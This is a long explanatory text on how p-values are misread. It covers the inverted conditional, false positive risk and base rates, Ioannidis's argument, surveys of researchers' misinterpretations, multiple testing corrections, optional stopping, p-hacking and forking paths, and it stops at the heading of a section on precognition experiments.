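A p-value has the form P(data | null), where the bar means "given", but the reader wants P(null | data), the probability that the null hypothesis is true given the data. Many people confuse the two, a mistake called the **inverted conditional**, and read p = 0.05 as a 5% chance that the result is a fluke. The two probabilities can be very different.

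### An American in Congress

Jacob Cohen, in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)* (1994), blames the mistake on a valid argument that breaks when someone adds the word "probably". Cohen, an American psychologist known for his work on statistical power, starts with the version that works:

1. If a person is a Martian, that person is not a member of Congress.
2. This person is a member of Congress.
3. Therefore this person is not a Martian.

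Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. Cohen then gives an example that he credits to Pollard and Richardson:

1. If a person is an American, that person is probably not a member of Congress.
2. This person is a member of Congress.
3. Therefore this person is probably not an American.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion is absurd. People reason the same way when they say that a significant result would be improbable if the null hypothesis were true, that such a result has occurred, and that the null hypothesis is therefore improbable.

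Congress has 535 voting members in a country of roughly 340 million people, so a randomly chosen American has about a 1 in 600,000 chance of being one. As a p-value, that would be about 0.0000016, far below any threshold in common use. The argument that a member of Congress is probably not American fails because it leaves out how often non-Americans sit in Congress. Cook (2011) points out in *Significance testing and Congress* that non-Americans are even less likely to be members. Membership is therefore evidence that a person is American.

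As with the lottery winner in the previous section, no rival hypothesis makes this result less surprising. But the null hypothesis can remain probable even when a rival does. Cohen's second example is a screening test for schizophrenia, which he takes to affect about 2% of adults. The test flags 95% of people who have the condition and clears 97% of those who do not. The null hypothesis is that a given adult does not have schizophrenia. A positive result has a 3% probability under the null, so it is significant at the 5% threshold, and it is about 32 times as probable if the person has the condition.

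In a group of 1,000 adults, about 20 have schizophrenia, and the test flags 19 of them. It also flags 3% of the other 980, or about 29 people. So about 60% of the people who test positive do not have schizophrenia, which means the null hypothesis that a person doesn't have it is more likely true than false even when the test rejects it. A positive result is good evidence of schizophrenia, but it raises the probability only from 2% to about 40%.

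The chance of being wrong can be large even when the p-value is much smaller than 0.05. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) describes an HIV test that wrongly gives a positive result to 1 in 10,000 uninfected people, used in a population where 1 person in 10,000 has the virus. A positive result has a p-value of 0.0001 under the hypothesis of no infection, but a person who tests positive has only about a 50% chance of being infected.

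### A thousand drugs

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) applies the same counting to research. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs in one trial each, and 100 of the drugs work while the other 900 do nothing. Each trial has a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power.

| | Test rejects the null | Test does not reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
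| Drug works | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Drug does nothing | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The researchers announce 125 findings, of which 45 are false. The **false positive risk**, the share of rejections in which the null is true, is therefore 45/125, or 36%. The false positive rate is 5%, matching the threshold, because it divides the same 45 mistakes by all 900 useless drugs, a number nobody can observe. A reader who picks up a paper is drawing from the 125 announced findings, so the 36% is the relevant figure.

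To get a formula, write π for the share of tested hypotheses that are true, meaning that a real effect exists. Among all tests, a share π × power are correct rejections and a share (1 − π) × α are mistaken ones. The false positive risk is the mistaken share divided by the sum of the two:

false positive risk = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π]

For the drugs, that is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.08) = 0.36. The table below applies the formula to other sets of 1,000 hypotheses at a threshold of 0.05.

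| Share that are true | Power | Real findings | False findings | False positive risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 10% | 50% | 50 | 45 | 47% |
| 10% | 20% | 20 | 45 | 69% |
| 1% | 80% | 8 | about 50 | 86% |

The threshold is the same in every row. Low power raises the risk of being wrong because it reduces the number of true positives but not the number of false positives, and Colquhoun cites estimates that low power is common. In 1962 Cohen examined 70 studies in social psychology and found an average power of 48% for medium effects and 18% for small ones. A 2013 estimate for neuroscience put median power between about 8% and 31%.

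For trials with 80% power, the false positive risk at α = 0.05 is 5% only if about 54% of the tested hypotheses are true. Someone who reads α = 0.05 as a 5% chance that a significant result is false is therefore assuming, probably without knowing it, that slightly more than half of the tested hypotheses are true. If researchers tested only sugar pills against identical sugar pills, every significant result would be false.

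The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. The odds that a rejection is correct equal the prior odds that the hypothesis is true multiplied by power/α. At 80% power and a 5% threshold, that multiplier is 16, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, propose that researchers use the ratio of power to α to describe an experiment before they run it. A significant result should raise anyone's confidence a good deal, but how confident they should be afterwards also depends on the prior odds.

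### When p is 0.049

The drug table groups all 125 rejections together, although some have p-values of 0.0001 and others of 0.049. A reader who knows only that a result was "significant" has to average over them. If the reported p-value is 0.049, the reader should instead ask how often the null is true among results with p-values close to 0.049, which is much more often than among all 125 rejections.

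Colquhoun simulated experiments that each compared two groups of 16 people using a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages. In 100,000 experiments there was no true difference, and in another 100,000 the true difference was one standard deviation, which gave the test 78% power. Among the experiments with no effect, 5% were significant, as expected, and 511 had p-values between 0.045 and 0.05. Among those with a real effect, about 78,000 were significant, but only 1,424 had p-values in that range.

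So about one in ten false positives fell just under the threshold, compared with fewer than one in fifty true positives, because a real effect of that size usually produces a much smaller p-value. If half of the tested hypotheses are true, the null hypothesis holds in 511 of the 1,935 results in the band (26%), but in only 6% of all significant results. If 10% of the hypotheses are true, it holds in 76% of the results in the band and 36% of all significant results.

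When a test has about 98% power to detect an effect and that effect is real, only about 0.5% of experiments give a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. When the null hypothesis is true, p-values are spread evenly, so 1% fall in that range. A p-value of 0.045 from such a test is therefore evidence for the null hypothesis, by about two to one, even though the test rejects it.

In *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2017), Colquhoun calls the two calculations "p-less-than" and "p-equals" and holds that only the second suits a single experiment. That seems right for someone reading one paper that gives the exact p-value. But in his 2014 abstract he claims that anyone who uses p = 0.05 to suggest a discovery will be wrong at least 30% of the time. Readers could easily take this to cover all significant results, though he says later in the same paper that the figure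 applies only to results close to 0.05. If half the hypotheses a researcher tested were true and the tests had good power, about 6% of their significant results over a career would be false positives.

### The smallest risk that a p-value allows

Colquhoun's simulation assumes a particular effect size. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, avoid this assumption by asking how strongly a given p-value could count against the null hypothesis if the alternative were as favourable as possible.

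Since p is uniformly distributed when the null hypothesis is true, its probability density is then 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. Sellke and colleagues represent the p-values from a real effect with a family of curves, f(p) = ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 and a smaller ξ piles more of the p-values up near zero. The evidence for a real effect is the height of that curve at the observed p, divided by 1. The calculation then takes three steps:

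1. Choose the ξ that makes the curve highest at the observed p. Setting the derivative of ln ξ + (ξ − 1) ln p to zero gives ξ = −1/ln p.
2. Put that value back into the curve. Its height is 1 / (−e p ln p), where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Turn the fraction over. The data leave the null hypothesis with odds of at least **−e p ln p** against the alternative, multiplied by whatever the odds were beforehand.

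The formula −e × p × ln(p) holds for p below 1/e, or about 0.37. For p = 0.05 it gives 2.718 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.407. If the null and the alternative were equally probable before the experiment, the null's probability afterwards is at least 0.407 / 1.407, or 29%.

| p-value | Smallest odds for the null | Null at least this probable, from 50% | Null at least this probable, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
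| 0.05 | 0.407 | 29% | 79% |
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 11% | 53% |
| 0.005 | 0.072 | 7% | 39% |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 2% | 14% |

The last column applies the same odds to a field where one hypothesis in ten is true. In that field, a hypothesis supported by a result with p = 0.01 has, at best, about an even chance of being true.

The bound is biased against the null hypothesis, as its inventors admit, because it uses the alternative that makes the null look worst. Sellke and colleagues say that if half of a set of drugs have no effect, typically close to 50% of those with p near 0.05 have no effect, as do about 15% of those with p near 0.01. On that view, a p-value of 0.05 often gives the reader almost no information about whether a drug works.

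This minimum is lower under other assumptions. For normally distributed data, it falls to 23% for p = 0.05 and 7% for p = 0.01 if any alternative is allowed, including one in which the true effect equals the observed one. Colquhoun's 2017 calculations, which treat the size of the effect as known, give a risk of 6% for p = 0.01 at even odds.

The bound also applies only to a precise null hypothesis, such as "the drug has no effect". Few treatments have an effect of exactly zero, but the argument still holds if the null means "very close to zero", provided that the range is narrow compared with the precision of the experiment, which it is not when the sample is enormous. Berger (2003) adds that for a one-sided hypothesis, such as "the drug is no better than the placebo and may be worse", the p-value and the probability of the null are often similar. Someone who was certain that a drug changes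 blood pressure and wanted to know only in which direction could read p = 0.03 as roughly a 3% chance of having the direction wrong. But most people who report p-values want to know whether there is an effect at all.

### Most published findings

John Ioannidis, a medical researcher, made this arithmetic famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005). He defines R as the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests, and shows that a significant finding is more likely true than false when power × R is greater than α. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, R has to exceed 1/16. So if more than about 6% of the hypotheses a field tests are true, most of its significant findings should be true, provided its studies are large enough and their analyses are unbiased.

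To reach the conclusion in his title, Ioannidis adds a term for bias, *u*: the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but which researchers nevertheless report as findings, through choices that the next section covers. He then works out several kinds of study:

- A well-run randomised trial with adequate power, testing a treatment that had a 50% chance of working, gives a finding that is true about 85% of the time.
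- Small early-phase trials give findings that are true about one time in four.
- Exploratory epidemiology, which searches health records and surveys for possible causes of disease, gives findings that are true about one time in five, even with good power, when one tested relationship is real for every ten that are not.
- Searches through thousands of genes, in which false leads outnumber real ones a thousand to one, give findings that are almost never true.

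Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 genetic variants for links to schizophrenia, of which about ten are real. With 60% power, a result that just crosses the 0.05 threshold raises the probability that a link is real from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. Colquhoun notes that geneticists who run such searches had many false positives in their early years and have since learned from this.

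The share of epidemiology findings that are true depends heavily on bias. Without bias, the formula gives 62%. Ioannidis gets 20% by assuming that bias turns 30% of the analyses that should have been negative into findings. With that much bias, only a quarter of findings would be true even if the studies had no statistical error.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) makes roughly this complaint. Goodman and Greenland agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but they call the proof partly circular, because the model severely weakens the evidence any study can provide, which guarantees the conclusion that most studies prove little. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the probability of a positive finding being true ranges from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, depending on the design, and that his formulas work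 with any p-value. He added that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05.

Goodman and Greenland have the stronger argument about the title of the 2005 paper. The paper shows that most findings are false if certain values for power, bias and R are right, but Ioannidis chose plausible values without measuring them. A later section covers measurements of how often findings hold up. Another criticism concerns the division of hypotheses into true and false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) examines the model for a world in which effects come in all sizes, where "true" can include effects too small to matter.

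Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, accept the argument but show that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. In the drug example, suppose the researchers retest each of the 125 drugs that passed the first trial, using the same power and threshold. The second trial is significant for 64 of the 80 drugs that work and about 2 of the 45 that do not, so the false positive risk drops from 36% to about 3%.

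### Students, teachers and doctors

People who know a great deal about research still invert the conditional. In 1986 Michael Oakes reported a survey of 70 academic psychologists in Britain. He described an experiment with 20 people in each of two groups and a significant result, p = 0.01, and asked them to mark six statements about it as true or false. All six were false. Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, repeated the exercise at six German universities with 44 psychology students who had passed a statistics course, 39 lecturers and professors who did not teach statistics, and 30 people who did. The instructions told them that several or none of the statements might be correct. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the percentage of each group that marked each statement as true:

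| What p = 0.01 means, according to the statement | Students | Lecturers and professors | Statistics teachers | British psychologists, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The null is certainly false | 34 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| You have the probability that the null is true | 32 | 26 | 17 | 36 |
| The research hypothesis is certainly true | 20 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| You can deduce the probability that the research hypothesis is true | 59 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
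| You know the probability that rejecting is the wrong decision | 68 | 67 | 73 | 86 |
| 99% of repeats would be significant | 41 | 49 | 37 | 60 |

Every student accepted at least one false statement, as did 90% of the lecturers and professors and 80% of the statistics teachers. The students accepted 2.5 false statements on average, and their statistics teachers accepted 1.9.

The fifth statement is the mistake in this section's title, and statistics teachers accepted it more often than students did. Rejecting the null is wrong only if the null is true, so the fifth statement makes the same claim as the second, which only 17% of the teachers accepted. Some teachers may have read the fifth statement as a remark about the long-run error rate, so the survey probably overstates how many would say outright that the null had a 1% chance of being true. The survey also included only thirty teachers.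 Still, most people in every group thought that the p-value told them their chance of being wrong.

Cohen says that 68 of Oakes's 70 psychologists inverted the conditional. But 68 appears to be the number who accepted at least one of the six statements, since Gigerenzer and colleagues report that 97% did so. That number would include people who made only some other mistake.

Warnings do not seem to help much. Falk and Greenbaum gave a similar question to Israeli students, added the option "none of the statements is correct", and had the students read a classic article that warns against these errors. Only 13% chose the right option. Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the errors partly on textbooks, starting with Guilford's in 1942, which taught that if a result "comes out one way, the hypothesis is probably correct". Sellke and colleagues call the usual teaching method, which stresses the formal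 definition and warns against misreading it, "an abysmal failure".

The evidence on doctors concerns screening rather than p-values, but the reasoning is the same. Slate Star Codex's *Statistical Literacy Among Doctors Now Lower Than Chance* (2013) describes a study in which researchers told obstetricians that 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, that 9 of those 10 test positive, and that about 89 of the other 990 also test positive. They then asked how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer. About 98 women test positive and 9 of them have cancer, so the answer is about 9%, but 74% of the obstetricians got it wrong. Those who got the statistics questions wrong were more likely to say that their statistics training had been good.

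### Is a hypothesis a ball from an urn?

Every figure for the false positive risk in this section depends on what share of the tested hypotheses are true, and some philosophers and statisticians deny that this share has any bearing on a particular test. Colquhoun's 2014 paper compares testing a drug chosen at random to picking a ball from an urn in which a fixed fraction of the balls are black. The comparison suits a company screening a library of compounds better than it suits a researcher who had good reasons to spend five years on one drug.

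Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, argue that these quantities are irrelevant to evaluating tests, add to the confusion, and distract from the evidence. Mayo (2019) heads her discussion of them "Fine for Luggage". Airport staff who scan thousands of bags can sensibly ask what share of the alarms come from harmless ones, but a scientist with a single hypothesis has no comparable series of cases.

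The econometrician Aris Spanos rejects a related charge by the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein that significance testing involves the fallacy of ignoring base rates. Spanos (2010) replies that their medical examples mislead because the error rates of a medical test are a poor analogy for those of a statistical test. In his lecture notes, *Statistical Inferences vs. Probabilistic Deductions*, Spanos (2019) adds that a screening calculation is pure deduction from probabilities taken as given, whereas a scientist who tests a hypothesis has to learn about the world from data.

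The false positive risk of a result depends on which class of hypotheses you put it in. A new cancer drug belongs to the class of all drugs, of all cancer drugs, and of all drugs from one laboratory, and each class has its own success rate. The risk also creates an awkward incentive, because a laboratory could cut it almost to zero by testing only claims that everyone already knows are true.

The critics are right that 36% is not simply "the probability that this drug does nothing". But a funder or a reader of many journals sees a stream of results, and for them the share of mistaken rejections is the number that matters. Doctors also use base rates for individuals, even though patients are not random draws. They start from a higher probability of pneumonia for a patient with a cough and a fever than for a person picked off the street. Similarly, the five years of work on the drug are a reason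 to start above 10%, but a starting figure is still needed.

Refusing to assign a prior probability doesn't make the 5% reading correct either. Mayo assigns no probability to a claim and does not treat p as the probability that the null is true. On her view, a test shows how well it has probed the claim. Calculating the probability of being wrong requires a prior, so reading the p-value as that probability implicitly assumes one. Colquhoun's 2017 paper calculates this prior for his well-powered experiment. For p = 0.05 to leave a 5% risk of being wrong, the researcher must have been 87% sure of a real effect before collecting any data. For p = 0.01 the figure is 55%, and for p = 0.001 it is 16%.

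Nobody knows the right prior for most hypotheses, and Colquhoun has made concessions on this. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, called his assumption that 10% of tested effects are real "wholly unrealistic". In his *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra*, Colquhoun (2015) restated his question as how to interpret p = 0.047 in a single experiment. His answer, a false positive risk of at least 26%, assumes even odds that the effect is real instead of a 10% chance. In 2014 he had said that his argument contained no subjective probabilities. In *A response to critiques of 'The reproducibility of research'* (Colquhoun, 2019), he called the false positive risk a Bayesian quantity, meaning one that depends on a prior, and conceded that there are infinitely many ways to calculate it and that his choice was arbitrary.

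Colquhoun therefore recommends working backwards, an idea he credits to Robert Matthews. Researchers would report the prior probability needed to bring the risk of a false positive down to 5%, and readers would judge whether that prior was plausible. He applies this to a study in *Science* that reported that electromagnetic stimulation of the brain improved memory, with p = 0.043 and a sample of eight. Even if that sample gave the test adequate power, which he doubts, a reader would need to have been 85% sure beforehand that the stimulation worked for the risk to be 5%.

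## How a test can reject a null hypothesis that is true

The calculations so far have assumed that a test with a threshold of 0.05 rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. In real studies the rate can be several times higher. Researchers run many tests, check the data as they come in, choose an analysis after seeing the results, trust faulty equipment or miscopy a number. Any of these can lead them to report rejecting a null hypothesis that is true.

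### Chance at the stated rate

A test rejects some true null hypotheses even when the researcher makes no mistake. Fisher's 1925 handbook set the limit of significance at about two standard deviations from the expected value. When the null hypothesis is true, chance alone produces results beyond that limit about 4.6% of the time. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *The Lying p Value* quotes Fisher's reasoning that a researcher using this limit would "follow up a false indication only once in 22 trials".

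The textbook chapter *Error control* explains that a 5% threshold limits mistaken rejections to 5% of all the tests a researcher runs. The false positive risk, which is the share of rejections that are mistaken, can be higher, and was 36% in the example of the thousand drugs.

Repeating the experiment is the most effective remedy. A fair coin gives a significant result in 3.5% of runs of 100 tosses, but two runs in a row are both significant only about 0.12% of the time. Lowering the threshold also helps, but it reduces power. *Error control* gives an example of weighing false positives against false negatives. Suppose a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, and the effect of interest is half a standard deviation. The threshold should then be 0.05 with 64 people in each group and 0.037 with 80.

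### Many tests

If 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses each use a threshold of 0.05, the chance that none of them rejects is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one rejection is 64%. The teaching page *Experimentwise Error Rate* gives the general formula for c independent tests at threshold α, 1 − (1 − α)^c, which comes to 22.6% for five tests at 0.05. According to the page, the chance never exceeds c × α, even when the tests are related.

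A study can reach 20 tests without anyone intending it. Victor, Elsäßer and colleagues (2010), in *Judging a plethora of p values*, describe a drug trial that grows to five arms, which allows 10 pairwise comparisons. The investigators then look separately at men, women, older and younger patients. Running all 10 comparisons in each of those four subgroups would add 40 tests.

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each p-value must be 0.0025 or lower. This limits the **familywise error rate**, the probability of at least one mistaken rejection across all the tests, to 5%. It works whether or not the tests are independent, because the probability of at least one mistake cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. However, the correction reduces power. At a threshold of 0.0025, the coin test rejects only at 66 or more heads or at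 34 or fewer, and its chance of detecting a coin that lands heads 60% of the time falls from 46% to 13%.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers often do not need such strict protection. A laboratory screening chemicals can tolerate a few false leads, as long as they are a small part of the list. The **false discovery rate** is the expected share of mistakes among the rejections, counted as zero when the tests reject nothing. Benjamini and Hochberg's method for keeping it below 5% has three steps:

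1. Put the p-values of all m tests in order, from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/m, and find the largest i for which the p-value is no bigger than this limit.
3. Reject that null hypothesis and every one with a smaller p-value.

"Controlling the False Discovery Rate" applies its method to a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments on 15 outcomes in 421 heart attack patients. Nine of the 15 p-values were below 0.05. Only three, for allergic reactions and two measures of bleeding, were below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033. The p-value for deaths in hospital was the fourth smallest, at 0.0095. This is below the paper's limit of 0.05 × 4/15, or 0.0133, so its method also rejects the hypothesis that the two treatments had the same death rate in hospital.

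The result for deaths passes only because the allergy and bleeding results were so strong. Had the investigators analysed deaths alongside 14 outcomes that showed nothing, the same p-value of 0.0095 would have failed. The guarantee applies on average to the list of four rejections, so a reader who cares only about deaths gets less assurance than the word "controlled" suggests. The 1995 proof also assumes that the tests are independent. Tests of 15 outcomes in the same patients are not, though later work extended the proof to many kinds of related tests. Colquhoun's 2014 paper uses "false discovery rate" to mean the false positive risk, which is a different quantity.

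*Error control* argues that whether scientists should correct for multiple tests depends on the claim they are making, so they don't need to correct for every test they run in a lifetime. If researchers will say that a treatment works when any one of three outcomes improves, they have three chances to be wrong about one claim and need to correct. They don't need to correct if they make three separate predictions and report on each, or if they will say the treatment works only when all three outcomes improve. Researchers could exploit this rule by declaring 45 predictions for 45 tests, so the chapter advises readers to ask whether a sensible theory predicted all 45, and to notice if only a few came true.

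### Stopping when the result is significant

The coin tester planned 100 tosses and one test. Suppose instead that the tester calculates p after every toss and stops as soon as it is 0.05 or less. A fair coin's p-value drifts up and down as data accumulate and often dips below 0.05 for a while, but this tester stops at the first dip and never sees it rise again. For data of this kind, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives the chance of rejecting a fair coin this way as 5.5% within 10 tosses, 10.7% within 20 and 22.7% within 100.

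The rates are higher for measurements on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure. Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated them in 1969 for a researcher who tests the data at equal intervals, using a threshold of 0.05 each time.

| Number of looks | Chance of rejecting a true null |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

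The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains that five looks produce a false positive less often than five independent tests, which would do so 23% of the time, because each look includes all the data from the looks before it. The last row, which *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also reports, means that a researcher who can keep collecting data and testing is certain to get a significant result eventually. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) gives 19% for five looks, but that is the figure for ten. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of two equally good treatments and also got about 14% for five looks.

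Looking early is often right, since a trial that has already shown a drug to save lives should not keep giving patients a placebo. Researchers can limit false rejections by planning the looks and using a stricter threshold at each one. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson, one of Armitage's two colleagues, with explaining this to doctors in a two-page note. Testing a true null hypothesis ten times at a threshold of 0.05 raises the chance of rejecting it to nearly 20%, and using a threshold of 0.0107 at each look brings it back to 5%.

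One common scheme, Stuart Pocock's, uses the same threshold at every look, such as 0.022 for three looks. Another, by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, is extremely strict at first and close to the usual 0.05 at the end, with thresholds of 0.0006, 0.0151 and 0.0472. Skovlund applied both to a finished trial of the drug tamoxifen in 350 breast cancer patients, as if the investigators had planned to look after 4, 7 and 10 years. After 4 years, 22 of 140 patients on tamoxifen had relapsed, compared with 34 of 126 without it (p = 0.0114). Pocock's rule would have stopped the trial there. O'Brien and Fleming's would have continued it until year 7, when p was 0.0001. Both rules lead to the same conclusion, but under Pocock's it would have rested on far fewer relapses, and Skovlund warns that early differences in survival can shrink or even reverse.

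### Choices made after seeing the data

Researchers also have to decide which measurements to use, whom to exclude and what to adjust for. Making these decisions after seeing the data and keeping whatever gives significance is called **p-hacking**. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (*False-Positive Psychology*, 2011) simulated 15,000 experiments in which the null hypothesis was true, with 20 people in each group, and counted how often a researcher with this flexibility could find p below 0.05.

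| What the researcher does | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measures two related outcomes, and tests each one and their average | 9.5% |
| Tests after 20 people per group, and adds 10 more per group if p is not below 0.05 | 7.7% |
| Tests with and without adjusting for gender, or looks for a different effect in men and women | 11.7% |
| Runs three conditions and reports whichever comparison works | 12.6% |
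| Does all four | 60.7% |

A stricter threshold helps less than one might hope. At 0.01, the researcher who does all four still rejects 21.5% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues then rejected a true null hypothesis using data from real students. They reported that, among 20 students, those who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who listened to a control song (p = 0.040). A song cannot change a date of birth, so the result had to be a false positive. In their full account, they disclosed that they had tested 34 students, played a children's song to a third group, asked a dozen questions, checked for significance after about every 10 students, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

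The simulation gives the error rate of a researcher who uses all four tricks on a true null hypothesis. It does not measure how many researchers do so or how many null hypotheses are true, so it does not show that most published results are false positives. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) recounts how the paper shook psychology by suggesting that they could be. The simulation does show that a reader who knows only the p-value cannot tell whether the error rate was 5% or 60%. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted using interim results to decide when to stop. *Error control* describes a count of 130 publications that measured aggression by letting people blast a rival with noise, and that scored the task in 157 different ways between them.

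Simmons and colleagues argue that a Bonferroni correction will not work here because nobody can count the choices. They proposed instead that journals require authors to disclose their stopping rule, every variable and every condition, and to report results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. Some readers misunderstood the paper. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) begin a retrospective by quoting a 2012 article that cites the paper as a reason for keeping its own sample small to avoid false positives, although a larger sample does not change the false-positive rate if its size is fixed in advance.

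### One analysis, when other data would have led to another

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the error rate can be wrong even when a researcher runs only one test.

Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher plots the results for men and women before testing anything. The gap between drug and placebo looks bigger among the women, so the researcher thinks of a hormonal explanation and runs one test, on the women. If the gap had been bigger among the men, the researcher would have thought of another explanation and tested the men. With equal numbers of men and women, this researcher rejects the null hypothesis whenever either group would have given p below 0.05. That happens 1 − 0.95^2, or 9.75%, of the time, almost twice the stated 5% error rate, even though the researcher ran only one test.

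A p-value is calculated partly from results that did not occur, so it depends on how the researcher would have analysed them. Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticise people for analyses they never ran, but say that anyone who uses p-values has accepted this way of reasoning. Choices that depend on the data can look like good practice. Rubin (2017), discussing the argument, gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire because of how it affects the consistency of the answers in that sample, but who might have kept it with a different sample.

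Nobody can observe what researchers would have done with other data, but Gelman and Loken found a useful comparison in two 2013 papers from the same psychology journal, both linking women's menstrual cycles to behaviour. One reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink, and compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. The other, on voting, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. The first reported an effect across all women, and the second reported opposite effects in single and married women. The first team replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that "fertile women wear red" doesn't specify which days count as fertile, which shades count as red or which women to include.

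Gelman and Loken argue that if researchers would have analysed different data differently, they cannot claim that their result would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. They sympathise with the objection that a paper should report what the researchers found, whatever they would have done otherwise. *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, Gelman's comment on Wasserstein and Lazar's statement, extends the point to confidence intervals and Bayesian methods. Some statisticians hold that likelihoods are immune to such manipulation, a claim that a later section examines.

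Preregistration is the most direct way to keep the data from influencing the choice of analysis. Before collecting data, researchers write down their whole plan, including the sample size, the exclusions and the exact test, and deposit it where they cannot alter it unnoticed. The analysis then cannot depend on the data, so the false positive rate stays at the intended 5%. Researchers can still adapt the analysis to the data if the plan is vague or if nobody compares it with the published paper. Gelman and Loken say that preregistration would hardly be possible for most of their own research, which uses public election data they already know well. They also say that they formed their most important hypotheses by looking at data.

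When new data are easy to collect, researchers can explore freely in a first study and then repeat it with a fixed plan. Brian Nosek and two colleagues did this with an experiment on political attitudes and perception. Their first result was large and significant, and they estimated that the repeat had a 99% chance of being significant too, but it gave p = 0.59.

### False assumptions and faulty instruments

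Even a preregistered test with a single analysis can reject a true null hypothesis too often if one of its other assumptions is false. Suppose the coin tester's software records every toss twice, so that 50 tosses are counted as 100. The test then rejects a fair coin about 12% of the time instead of 3.5%, and you can't detect the error from the p-value.

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that, according to relativity, cannot travel faster than light. The difference was six standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance about once in 500 million experiments. OPERA had timed about 16,000 neutrinos and allowed for every source of error it knew about.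 Its physicists declined to offer an explanation and asked others to look for a mistake.

In November the OPERA team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same answer. This ruled out one possible error, but the team had used the same timing equipment. Early in 2012 they found a badly connected optical cable, which made the neutrinos seem about 73 nanoseconds early, and a clock that ran slightly fast, which offset about 15 nanoseconds of that error. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, timed seven neutrinos and found no sign that they were faster than light. After OPERA corrected its measurement, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the margin of error.

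The p-value of 0.000000002 measured how easily random variation alone could produce the neutrinos' early arrival. No threshold, however strict, would have revealed the cable fault, and more neutrinos would have made the wrong arrival time look more certain. Checking the equipment and measuring with a different instrument exposed the mistake.

### P-values that do not match their own tests

Unlike in the cases above, a paper sometimes reports a p-value below 0.05 when the correct value is higher. Psychology papers usually report a test's statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value. The first two determine the third, so anyone can check it. For example, a paper that reports a t-statistic of 2.00 with 28 degrees of freedom and "p < 0.05" for a two-sided test is wrong, because the p-value is 0.055.

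In 2011, Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts checked the results reported in 281 psychology articles against the articles' own statistics. About 18% of the results did not match, and about 15% of the articles had at least one error that moved a result across the significance threshold. The errors often favoured what the researchers had expected. Entropic Thoughts concludes from the 15% that researchers report significance correctly only 85% of the time. This overstates the problem, because the 15% counts articles with at least one error, and an article contains many tests.

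Michèle Nuijten and colleagues automated the check with a program called statcheck. In 2016 they reported on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. Half of the articles that used significance tests had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic and degrees of freedom, and one in eight had a mismatch large enough that it may have changed the conclusion. Such mismatches were more common among results reported as significant, which could mean that authors check unwelcome results more carefully. The program can mistake a legitimate correction for an error, so a person needs to check the results it flags. Authors and journals can run it before publication with little effort.

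### Nine experiments on seeing the future

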